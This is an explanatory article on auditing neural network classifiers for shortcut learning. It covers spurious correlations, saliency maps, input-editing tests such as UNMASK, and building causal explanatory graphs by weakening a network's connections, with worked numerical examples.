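# Auditing a neural network classifier with a causal explanatory graph

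## Classifiers, shortcuts and causal graphs

A causal explanatory graph is a reduced map of a trained neural network. For one task, such as recognising one class of image, it keeps the parts that change the network's output when altered, and the links between them. Many papers call such a map a circuit. *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks* (Ahmad, Bereux and colleagues, 2023) proposes that these graphs can be used to audit a model, because they expose what drives its predictions. An auditor mostly looks for things that should not drive them, such as a background that happens to go with the right answer.

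### A small classifier

A classifier takes an input and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. LeNet, the small digit-recognition network that Ahmad and colleagues use to explain their method, takes a grid of grey values. Its first layer slides six small filters over the grid, and each filter produces a map of where a particular pattern, such as a short slanted stroke, occurs. Later layers combine these maps. The last hidden layer has 84 nodes, and the output layer has ten, one per digit. For now, a node means a single unit or a whole filter. Its activation is the number, or map of numbers, it outputs for a given image. A weight is the multiplier on a connection between two nodes, and it is set during training and then stays fixed.

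The score for a class is its logit. Shrink the last hidden layer to three nodes with activations 2, 1 and 0.5, and let their weights into the output "3" be 1.5, −1 and 2. The logit for "3" is then

2 × 1.5 + 1 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 = 3.

Suppose a network has only two classes, "3" and "8", with logits of 3 and 2. To get probabilities, the network raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which gives "3" a probability of e³ / (e³ + e²), or about 0.73. If the logit for "8" then falls to 0, the probability of "3" rises to about 0.95, although the evidence for "3" has not changed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman used logits for this reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), and Ahmad and colleagues also measure effects on logits.

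### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) defines a correlation between a label and an input feature as spurious if the feature is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way, however strong the correlation is. Someone must first decide which features are relevant, so statistics alone cannot determine which correlations are spurious. In photographs of birds, for example, water tends to appear behind waterbirds. The water is spurious if the task is to classify the bird by its body, but the body would be spurious if the task were to classify by habitat.

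Waterbirds live near water, so the correlation between waterbirds and water backgrounds would remain even if the data were collected perfectly. Other correlations result from how the data were collected. If a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird photographs, it predicts the label in this dataset but not elsewhere. Inputs distorted in this way by a skewed collection process are called biased inputs.

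A spuriously correlated cue becomes a shortcut when the trained model uses it. In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a network to tell stars from moons. Every star was at the top right or bottom left of the image, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved, because it had learned their positions. A rule based on shape would also have passed the original test, as would one based on the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A test set from the same source as the training set therefore cannot show which of these rules the network learned.

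The same review describes a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the X-ray, and based its predictions on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

Test accuracy can favour the classifier that performs worse on new data. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained one classifier to separate newsgroup posts on atheism from posts on Christianity. They trained a second on the same posts after removing many of the features that do not generalise, such as header information and author names, which are very informative in this dataset. On held-out posts, the first classifier scored 94.0% and the second 88.6%. On a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, the first scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%.

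Training produces shortcuts because it adjusts the weights to reduce error on labelled examples without specifying how the network should reach the label. When a cue and a relevant feature both predict the label, the network often relies on the cue because it is easier to learn or less noisy. Steinmann and colleagues add that very large networks can memorise the few training examples that lack the cue, so they never have to learn the relevant feature from them. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a simplified problem in which the true label depends on a combination of inputs and the spurious feature is simpler. It proves that the spurious feature competes with the true signal during training and eventually suppresses it.

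Still, a classifier does not always learn a spurious correlation as a shortcut. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) trained sound classifiers on data that paired each of five target sounds with an irrelevant background sound, then tested the same models with and without the background. Removing it significantly worsened recognition of applause, birds, cars and liquids, but not of dogs, whose recordings had been paired with a ticking clock. An auditor who finds a suspicious pattern in the training data therefore still has to test whether the model relies on it.

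### Saliency maps and their critics

The usual tool for that examination has been the saliency map, which scores each part of an input by how much it matters to the prediction. Simonyan and colleagues computed theirs from the gradient. If a class score were a weighted sum of pixel values, the weights would show how much each pixel counts. A deep network is nonlinear, but close to a particular image it behaves approximately like a weighted sum, with each pixel's weight given by the derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel. One backward pass through the network computes all the derivatives. A bright pixel on the map is one where a tiny change would move the score a lot.

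Two complaints about these maps led to causal graphs. The more familiar one is that the maps are noisy, with bright specks scattered over parts of the picture that seem unrelated to the object. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019), Kim, Seo and colleagues replaced the top left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, with a 10-by-10 patch of random pixels and trained a network on the result. Accuracy barely changed, but the saliency maps highlighted the patch even though it carried no information about the class.

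Kim and colleagues conclude that the maps can be untruthful. That may be a little strong, since a non-zero gradient does mean that the score shifts slightly when the patch changes. They attribute the specks to networks failing to filter out irrelevant features during the forward pass. Other explanations are that the gradient jumps abruptly, that the score has flattened out so that important pixels get small derivatives, or that the specks are accurate and the network does depend on them. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes it as uncertain whether the noise reflects features of the model or limits of the method. This is a serious defect for an audit, because a speck on an irrelevant object may or may not indicate a shortcut, and the map gives no way to tell.

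The other complaint is that even a perfectly clean map scores only the input, so it cannot show how the network's internal parts interact to produce the prediction. Those parts matter for shortcuts. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compares networks trained on skewed and on clean data and finds shortcut learning spread through the whole network, with shallow layers mostly encoding the spurious feature and deep layers mostly losing the relevant one. A map can also be uninformative about the input itself. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) gives the example of a dog photograph whose maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" could look essentially the same.

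Such maps can still help people notice a shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning. Ten students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow or background as a possible cue. After the students saw pictures highlighting the image regions behind each prediction, three trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

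Snow is an easy case, though, because it occupies its own region. A map of regions cannot separate two properties that share the same pixels, such as the shape of a wing and the pattern on it, and it cannot show a cue that belongs to the whole image, such as its frequency content. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) notes that networks also exploit shortcuts in frequency content. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of experiments with human users, judges saliency maps valuable for detecting bias but finds inconsistent results even on tasks that seem to suit them.

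### Interventions, and what "causal" means here

An intervention sets a part of the network, or of its input, to a chosen value and records the change in output. In the three-node example above, setting the first node's activation to 0 and leaving the others unchanged lowers the logit for "3" from 3 to 0. The treatment effect is the output with the intervention minus the output without it, which here is −3. Setting only the second node to 0 instead raises the logit from 3 to 4, an effect of +1, so that node had been lowering the logit for "3". An ablation removes a node like this by replacing its activation with zero or some other neutral value.

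The notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. P(Y | X = x) is the distribution of Y among cases where X happens to equal x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution of Y when someone reaches in and makes X equal x. The two can differ a great deal. Among ordinary photographs, the prediction "wolf" may go along with snow merely because snow goes along with wolves, and the classifier could be responding to the animal. To find out, take a photograph of a husky, put snow behind it, leave the dog untouched and read the logit again. Averaging over many photographs gives the average causal effect of snow:

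E[Y | do(snow)] − E[Y | do(no snow)].

Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser base their idea of explanation on this contrast in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020). They adopt a philosophical account in which a good explanation picks out "difference-makers", factors that would change the outcome if they were manipulated.

Causal claims in medicine are hard to establish partly because nobody can give one patient both drug A and drug B and compare the two outcomes. With a neural network, by contrast, a researcher can run the same input through the same model under any intervention and observe every result, as Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020).

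The causal claims here are about what causes the model's output, not about causes in the world. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) distinguishes the numbers fed to an algorithm from the real features of the object; only the numbers need to cause the output. For example, snow in an image can cause a classifier to output "wolf", although snow has no effect on whether an animal is a wolf. A causal graph that includes a snow-detecting node would then correctly describe a bad classifier.

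*Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (2021) observes that, conversely, something in the world may influence a prediction indirectly even when the matching model input has no effect. For example, a classifier might not use an input for the month, but winter would still raise the number of "wolf" predictions by putting snow in the photographs.

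### The idea before 2023, and the promise of an audit

The name "explanatory graph" predates the causal version. Zhang, Cao and colleagues introduced it in *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph* (2017), which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2018. They studied convolutional networks, the family of filter-based image networks that includes LeNet. One filter in such a network often responds to several things, such as both the head and the neck of a horse, so their method splits each filter's responses into separate part patterns. Each pattern becomes a node, and an edge joins patterns in neighbouring layers that tend to be active together and to keep the same relative position across images. They fit the graph from the top layer down, choosing the patterns and positions that best account for the recorded activations, without human labels for the parts.

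The procedure never alters the network. Each node in this graph therefore represents something the network responds to, but the procedure doesn't show whether the prediction would change without it. A follow-up, *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* (2018), calls the graph "just a rough representation" of what the network has learned.

*Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) used interventions to measure how inputs affect a network's output. It treated the network as a structural causal model, a set of variables in which a fixed function computes each variable from its direct causes. An ordinary feedforward network already has this form, layer by layer. The paper defined the effect of setting input x to the value α as E[y | do(x = α)] minus a baseline, the average of that expectation over the values x can take. Ahmad and colleagues credit the paper with being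 the first to view networks this way, though it cites earlier work by Kocaoglu and colleagues from 2017. The method addresses the criticism that saliency scores are not causal. But its calculation substitutes out the hidden nodes and keeps only inputs and outputs, so it doesn't show what happens inside the network.

Vig and colleagues used mediation analysis to study the components inside a language model. In medicine, this method can separate a drug's own effect on a disease from the effect of the aspirin that patients take for the headaches the drug causes. In the study, the aspirin's role is played by a neuron or by an attention head, which controls how much one word draws on another. The model was GPT-2, which predicts the next word. After "The nurse said that", it gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. The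 total effect is the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

Vig and colleagues measured the indirect effect, the share that flows through one component, by keeping the word "nurse" and setting only that component to the value it would have had with "man". The direct effect comes from changing the word while holding the component at its old value. On a related set of sentences, intervening on 10 of the 144 attention heads in the small version of GPT-2 matched the effect of intervening on all of them. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so those reductions had already lowered the total that the ten matched.

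That work measures how much each component contributes, alone or in groups, but does not map which components act through which others. Ahmad and colleagues combined a graph with interventions, weakening or cutting a network's connections to find the nodes a class depends on. In their abstract, they claim that the graphs "can audit model behavior and express the actual causes underlying its performance", and they list biased inputs among the problems that older methods fail to handle.

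Ahmad and colleagues promise more than they demonstrate. They test whether the graphs are stable, whether the chosen nodes matter and whether masking other nodes can repair errors, but they never plant a known spurious correlation and check that the graph reveals it. The closest they come is an example in which a network misclassified a photograph of a white wolf as a Malamute, a sled dog, and the graph's two strongest features were on the animal's head and body. They also state that they do not aim to extract abstractions a human can interpret. Their graph can therefore establish that a certain filter drives the prediction "wolf" without showing whether that filter responds to fur or to snow.

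## Stating the question and testing reliance from outside

Tests that edit the input, such as adding snow behind a husky, do not require examining the network's internals. An auditor should run them first because they take little effort and because the auditor needs a specific question before graphing those internals, and "Does this model use shortcuts?" is too vague.

### Fixing the question

Before running anything, the auditor writes down the class or decision, the examples, the output measure, the suspected cue and the size of effect that would matter. For the husky classifier, the question might be whether replacing the grass background with snow in photographs of huskies raises the "wolf" logit by at least 0.5 on average.

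The choice of output measure affects how large an edit's effect looks. Suppose a classifier has two classes and an edit narrows the gap between their logits by 0.7. If the gap was 4.6, the leading class drops from a probability of 0.99 to 0.98. If the gap was only 0.7, it drops from 0.67 to 0.50. The effects are equal in logits, but in probabilities the first looks negligible and the second large. Another option is the loss, the error score that training minimises. It is usually minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct label. The loss falls when an edit pushes the model towards the right answer, so its change also shows whether the cue was helping or hurting.

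Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measure the logit of the class that an image classifier originally predicted. They treat a cue as evidence for that class if removing it lowers the logit by more than a set threshold. An auditor who counted only changed labels would miss cues whose removal lowers the logit this much without changing the predicted label.

The choice of examples also determines the direction of the edit. Adding snow to photographs that lack it may have a different effect from removing it from photographs that have it. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) estimates the two effects separately for properties of text and finds that they can differ substantially. The auditor also has to decide in advance how large a shift matters, because with enough examples even a shift of a tenth of a percentage point becomes statistically significant.

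### Correlation in the data is not reliance

Audits often confuse three claims about a cue:

- The cue correlates with the label in the data.
- The model makes more errors when the cue points to the wrong label.
- Changing only the cue changes the prediction.

Only the last of these is reliance. Much of the evidence that they differ comes from natural language inference, a task in which a classifier takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for the standard datasets, and their writing habits made some words predictive of the label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) gives the example of a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, which a worker contradicted by writing that she "is not taking money for any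 of her sticks". Negation words like "not" became a cue for contradiction, and a simple classifier could do well without the premise.

Models trained on such data can still use the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this with RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that researchers often train as a classifier. On SNLI, one of these datasets, a version that saw only the hypothesis reached 70% accuracy, and a full version that saw both sentences reached 91%. Srikanth and Rudinger then took examples that a hypothesis-only model had got right, kept the hypothesis, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. A model relying on the hypothesis alone would keep giving the old label. The full model gave the new one 76% to 90% of the time for five of the six kinds of label change, but only 42% of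 the time when the label went from neutral to entailment.

The title is therefore slightly overstated. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets and found that models trained on full inputs may still rely on such cues, depending on the task and data.

Conversely, a model can link features that hardly correlate in its training data. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023) studied 40 classifiers of facial attributes. They altered a photograph until one classifier's score fell by 0.6, or could fall no further, and checked whether another classifier's score also changed. The labels "male" and "big nose" correlated strongly in the training data and in the predictions, yet altering a photograph to lower one score hardly affected the other. "Pointy nose"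 and "smiling" correlated only weakly, but their scores moved together.

Cohen and colleagues also tested their method by planting a dependence, adding 0.3 times the score for arched eyebrows to the score for smiling. On an example face, the change in the eyebrow score relative to the change in the smiling score rose from 0.01 to 0.97. This supports the method, but the method can miss a cue that the image generator behind the edits cannot vary.

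### Errors where the cue misleads

To test whether a model errs more when a cue misleads it, an auditor divides the test examples into groups by label and cue together. With two kinds of bird and two backgrounds, there are four groups, including waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in whichever group the model does worst:

worst-group accuracy = min over (label, cue) of accuracy(label, cue).

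Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, measured it on three datasets. For Waterbirds, they pasted birds from photographs onto new backgrounds so that 95% of the training birds had a matching background. CelebA contains celebrity faces, and MultiNLI (MNLI) is another inference dataset.

| Dataset | Label | Cue | Smallest training group | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
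|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Kind of bird | Background | 56 of 4,795 | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | Hair colour | Gender | 1,387 of 162,770 | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | Inference label | Negation word | 1,521 of 206,175 | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Average accuracy hides the failures because the groups differ so much in size. On the Waterbirds dataset, Sagawa and colleagues weighted each test group by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land made up about 1.2% of that data, so a model could misclassify every one of them and lose only about 1.2 points of average accuracy. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) likewise finds ordinary accuracy inadequate when a dataset is strongly biased. It also notes the practical problem that somebody has to label the groups.

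Low worst-group accuracy is a good reason to suspect reliance but does not establish it, because the group may be hard for other reasons. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) show how much the result depends on the test examples. The suspected cue was word overlap, since a hypothesis that repeats the premise's words is often entailed by it, so they tested a large RoBERTa model on pairs with high overlap but no entailment. The model got 93.6% right when the pairs came from MNLI and 56.2% when they came from HANS, a set of test sentences built to expose this shortcut. But many HANS sentences also require grammar that is rare in MNLI, such as the passive voice, so overlap may not account for the whole gap.

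Worst-group accuracy can also depend on the mix of examples within a group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the species of birds in the minority group of Waterbirds, and most of the training methods it compared then had notably lower worst-group accuracy.

### UNMASK: finding candidate cues

To test reliance itself, the auditor has to change the cue. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this process for text, from proposing cues to testing them. Its main experiment uses MNLI and two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, because earlier work had established which cues each classifier exploits.

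The pipeline starts with 5,000 training examples, balanced across the labels. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, reads them in small batches without their labels and proposes surface patterns that the task should not depend on. Each proposal includes a rule, a line of Python code that returns true or false for any example. One rule returns true if the hypothesis contains any of 21 negation words, such as "no", "never" and "mustn't". Because each pattern is defined in code, the pipeline can count it in the data and later check that an edit has removed it. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the rules, and GPT-4o rewrites faulty ones. Of 625 proposals, 172 distinct, working rules remained.

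A statistical filter then looks for correlation with a label. It measures the strength of the correlation as an odds ratio. In the MNLI sample, 53% of the pairs with a listed negation word were contradictions, which is odds of 0.53/0.47, or about 1.13. The odds ratio for this cue is 2.86, so the odds among the remaining pairs were about 0.39, meaning that roughly 28% of them were contradictions. (Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the 2.86 to the word "never" in their introduction, but in their results it belongs to the whole list.)

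With 172 rules and three labels, there are 516 possible associations, and at the usual 5% level about 26 would look significant by chance. The filter therefore corrects for the number of tests, requires an odds ratio of at least 1.5, and repeats the test on the 30% of examples it held out. It also drops rules that predict the label poorly and rules that are true of nearly every example of a label, since the latter may be part of the label's definition. It then groups rules that tend to occur together, keeps the best of each group, and passes on the top ten.

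### UNMASK: testing the model

The pipeline next checks how the model behaves when the cue does not match the label. It takes pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, and measures how often the model labels them as contradictions. If that rate is significantly higher than for pairs without the cue, the cue goes on to the editing stage. All ten cues passed this test on both models.

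Removing a cue from text may change the right answer, a difficulty that does not arise with snow. Joshi and colleagues contrast a director's name in a film review, which is irrelevant to whether the review is positive, with the word "not" in "The differential will not grow". Deleting "not" reverses the meaning of the sentence, so a good model should change its prediction. A model relies on "not" spuriously when it treats the word as sufficient for contradiction whatever the premise says. An edit that tests for this has to remove the word without changing the correct label.

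GPT-4o therefore rewrites each example so that the rule returns false but the relationship between the sentences stays the same. Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without seeing the intended label, and the pipeline accepts the edit only if the two labels match. Otherwise, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again, up to a limit.

Suppose that four accepted edits remove a negation word and change the model's probability of "contradiction" as follows:

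| Pair | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.93 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.15 |

The average change is −0.42/4 = −0.105, a drop of 10.5 percentage points. Ravuru and Srivastava confirm a cue only if the average drop exceeds 3 points and is significant at the 1% level. The standard deviation of the changes is about 0.084, so the standard error is 0.084/√4 = 0.042, and the average is 2.5 standard errors below zero. With only four pairs, that is well short of significance at that level. With forty pairs and the same average and spread, the average would be almost eight standard errors below zero.

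By that standard, they confirmed nine of the ten cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same verdicts for three separately trained copies of each model. Five of the ten show the range:

| Cue | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average change (points) | Edited pairs | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in both sentences | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | 106 | Yes | Yes |
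| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | 93 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | 421 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | 78 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | 27 | No | No |

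An auditor who stopped at the disagreement check would have reported ten shortcuts in RoBERTa, but the edits confirmed only six. The odds ratio would not have been a better guide, because the cue with the highest ratio failed on both models.

Ravuru and Srivastava conclude too much when they take that failure as a sign that neither model exploits the cue. The average drop of 7.4 points is well above their threshold and close to the 7.9 for negation words, but it comes from 27 pairs. They put the test's power at 0.34, so it would miss a real effect of the observed size about two times in three. The same conclusion is better supported for RoBERTa's other three failures, because its average drops for those cues were below 3 points.

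On film-review sentences and full film reviews, the same statistical filter found cues such as "excellent" and "awful", with odds ratios averaging about 5. Removing them changed BERT's probabilities by only 0.26 and 0.67 points on average, and none of the 13 testable cues passed. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, since sentiment words are what the task is about. BERT may still use "awful", because the edits had to keep the review negative and so left other negative wording for the model to use. The null result means that the prediction did not depend on those particular words.

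The result was the opposite on CivilComments, a toxicity dataset. All ten cues passed on both models, with drops of 24 to 67 points. Seven of the cues concerned religion, race, sexual orientation or related social issues. The largest drop came from derogatory words such as "idiot", which many people would consider relevant to toxicity. We can measure the effect of such a word by editing the text, but someone still has to decide whether the effect is a fault.

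Ravuru and Srivastava then used the cues to form groups for retraining, instead of labelling groups by hand. BERT's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with a published 70.1% with hand-labelled groups. On HANS, their best method raised BERT from 52.4% to 65.0%. Cues from simple word statistics raised it to about 60% in a single run, so much of the gain did not need the full pipeline.

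### What else an edit changes

Reliance means that the output changes when the cue changes and everything else stays fixed. But an edit that changes the cue usually changes something else too. Reber and colleagues studied reward models, which score a chatbot's answers, and found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos when rewriting text for some other purpose. To see how much this mattered, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured the effect of beginning with a vowel, which should be about zero. One such review scored −7.6, and a rewrite that began with a consonant scored −5.6. The vowel appeared to lower the score by 2 points because the rewrite had also removed the typos.

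Their remedy is to rewrite twice. When the same review was rewritten again to begin with a vowel, it still scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites, both free of typos, gives the correct effect of zero. The method assumes that the unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and that their effect on the score simply adds to the cue's effect.

UNMASK compares the original with a single rewrite, so it has no such correction. This may matter most for its largest effect, the 15-point drop after reducing the number of words that appear in both sentences. Leaving at most two shared words means replacing much of a sentence, and some of the drop could come from the unfamiliar wording. The pipeline also removes several cues together when they occur in one example, so Ravuru and Srivastava describe the measured drop as an upper bound on each cue's own contribution.

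This estimate of reliance may not always be an upper bound. In one of their examples, the original hypothesis states that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form because "no one knows" the style. The edited version uses "cannot" and "unknown" instead, which removes the listed words but leaves the sentence as negative as before. If the model responds to negation in general, an edit like this will understate its reliance.

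An edit can also change the correct label. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 left the label unchanged, including 45 of the 50 for language inference. The failures were mostly subtle, such as "never" softened to "rarely". Still, if 10% of edits weaken a contradiction and each lowers the probability of contradiction by 0.3, those edits alone produce an average drop of 3 points, the pipeline's threshold. The confirmed effects on MNLI are above that threshold, at 6.7 to 15.0 points.

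Images sometimes allow cleaner edits. Each picture in Waterbirds is a composite of a bird and a background, so an auditor can replace the background without changing any of the bird's pixels.

### What remains for a graph

Even a perfect edit gives no information about where in the network the cue has its effect. Wang and Lu look inside by running an image classifier twice, once on an image with the cue and once on a copy without it. At a chosen layer of the first run, they replace the activations at the cue's location with those from the second, then let the run continue. Their score is the share of the cue's effect that this undoes:

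(logit with cue − logit after replacement) / (logit with cue − logit without cue).

Suppose the logit is 6 with the cue and 4 without it. If replacing the cue's region at an early layer lowers the logit to 4.2, the score is 0.9. If replacing it at a deep layer lowers the logit only to 5.8, the score is 0.1, and changing that region no longer has much effect. Wang and Lu find that the differences caused by the cue spread to other locations before replacement stops working. Editing the photograph would give the same total effect of 2 in either case. Their method requires knowing the cue's location in advance. It also replaces whole regions of a layer, so it does not identify the particular nodes involved.

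A graph of those nodes could also show which other features share a node with the cue. Removing "no" may affect BERT through a node that responds to negation in general, or through one that responds to only a few words. A node that responds to snow may also respond to white fur. Editing the input can distinguish these cases only if someone thinks to try the right edits.

The same limit applies to the choice of cues. UNMASK covers only patterns that someone could write as a line of code, which excludes topic and style, and only those that already correlate with a label. A dependence like the one between pointy noses and smiling, which were barely correlated in the training data, would probably never reach UNMASK's editing stage. A causal graph starts instead from the parts of the network that change the output, so in principle it can include the effect of a cue that nobody suspected.

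## Building a graph by weakening a network's connections

Ahmad and colleagues look for the parts of a network that change its output by weakening the connections leaving one node at a time and measuring how the score for one class changes. They compare a weight to a switch, because it controls how much of a node's signal reaches the next layer. Their method starts at the output and works back towards the input. They posted it as a preprint in May 2023 and published a revised version at WACV, a computer vision conference, in January 2024. The two versions use different statistical tests and different names for the nodes the method finds.

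### Removing one node's signal

The auditor first chooses a class and a set of examples of it, such as photographs of wolves. The network should classify these examples correctly, since the WACV version assumes that the outputs agree with the true labels. The auditor then takes a node in the last hidden layer and multiplies the weight on its link to the class by a factor β. Setting β to 0 removes the link, and setting it to 0.5 halves its strength. Every other weight stays the same. For node j and image x, the treatment effect is

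TE_j(x) = y(x; βw_j) − y(x; w_j),

where y is the logit for the class and w_j is the node's original weight.

Each node in the last hidden layer adds its weight times its activation to the logit, so the effect there is (β − 1) × w_j × a_j(x), where a_j(x) is the activation. Take a wolf classifier with three hidden nodes, and suppose that one responds to pointed ears, one to snow and one to dog collars:

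| Node | Mean activation | Weight into "wolf" | Mean contribution | Mean effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | 1.0 | 2 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| Snow | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| Collar | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.2 |

The "wolf" logit averages 3.0, and removing the snow node's link lowers it to 1.8. If these effects are statistically significant, the preprint by Ahmad and colleagues calls the ear and snow nodes "necessary" and the collar node "distracting". The WACV version uses the terms "critical" and "harmful" instead. The necessary nodes go into the graph and the distracting ones onto a separate list.

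The calculation doesn't use the names "ears", "snow" and "collar". The auditor sees only three numbered nodes, and the results would be the same if the node named "snow" responded to the wolf's tail.

The words "necessary" and "distracting" can also mislead. Without the snow node, the logit of 1.8 may still be the highest of any class, so the node may not be necessary for the prediction. If the node also adds 1.2 to "husky", removing it does not narrow the gap between the two classes. The collar node may be useful rather than distracting, since an animal with a collar is probably not a wolf.

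### Testing whether an effect is significant

The effect varies between images, so the auditor has to judge whether an average such as +0.2 could be due to chance. The preprint uses a z-test. If n images give an average effect m with a standard deviation s, then

z = m / (s / √n).

If the true average effect were zero, z would fall between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. At the 0.05 level, a node is therefore necessary if its z is below −1.96 and distracting if it is above 1.96. The WACV version uses a two-sided t-test, which computes the same ratio but has a slightly higher cut-off for small samples (2.06 for 25 images).

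Suppose that all three effects in the wolf classifier have a standard deviation of 1:

| Node | Mean effect | z on 25 images | z on 400 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | −2.0 | −10 | −40 |
| Snow | −1.2 | −6 | −24 |
| Collar | +0.2 | 1 | 4 |

The collar node has an average effect of 0.2 on both 25 images and 400, but it fails the significance test on 25 and easily passes on 400. As with edits to the input, a significant effect may not be important, so the auditor also has to look at effect sizes.

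A node with a small average effect can still have a large effect on a few images. If the collar node has an activation of 10 on 4% of the images and 0 on the rest, its mean activation is 0.4 and the standard deviation of its effect is about 1, as in the table. But on the images where it is active, removing it raises the logit by 5. A sample of 25 would contain about one such image. A node that responds to a rare cue, such as a photographer's signature, could behave the same way, so the auditor should check the effects on individual images as well as the average.

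The test has a stranger property at the last hidden layer. The mean and the standard deviation of the effect are both proportional to the size of the weight and to 1 − β, so these cancel, leaving

z = −(sign of w_j) × √n × (mean of a_j) / (standard deviation of a_j).

A node with a weight of 0.001 therefore gets the same z as a node with the same activations and a weight of 5. The formula also gives a higher z to nodes whose activation hardly varies. A node with the same activation on every image would have an infinite z, yet it carries no information about what is in the image.

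All this assumes that the test uses the variation between images, which is the natural reading of the preprint. But in their supplement, Ahmad and colleagues describe using the mean and variance "over all possible changes in one subgraph", which could mean that they compare each node's effect with those of the other nodes in its layer. A node would then be significant if its effect stood out from the others, and adding images would not push small effects over the threshold. An auditor who repeats the method has to choose one of these tests and say which. With either test, some of the thousands of nodes tested will pass by chance.

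### Working back towards the input

The necessary nodes in the last hidden layer become the targets for the layer below. For each node in that layer, the auditor weakens all of its links to the targets at once, leaves its other links alone and measures the class logit again. The nodes that pass become the next set of targets, and the process repeats until it reaches the input. Ahmad and colleagues limit which links they weaken because intervening on every connection would take too long in a large network.

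Suppose the layer below the wolf classifier's ear, snow and collar nodes has two nodes, P and Q, each with an activation of 1. The ear node's activation is 0.7P + 0.3Q, the snow node's is 0.8Q and the collar node's is 0.4P. The targets are the ear and snow nodes.

- Removing P's links to the targets lowers the ear node's activation by 0.7, so the logit changes by −0.7 × 2 = −1.4.
- Removing Q's links to the targets lowers the ear node's activation by 0.3 and the snow node's by 0.8, so the logit changes by −0.3 × 2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = −1.8.

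P also feeds the collar node, which lowers the "wolf" score. The auditor leaves that link in place because the collar node is not a target. Cutting it too would make P's effect −1.2 instead of −1.4. A node that affected the score only through the collar node would have no links to any target, so the auditor would never test it. For example, a node that suppressed the collar node would support "wolf" but be missing from the graph.

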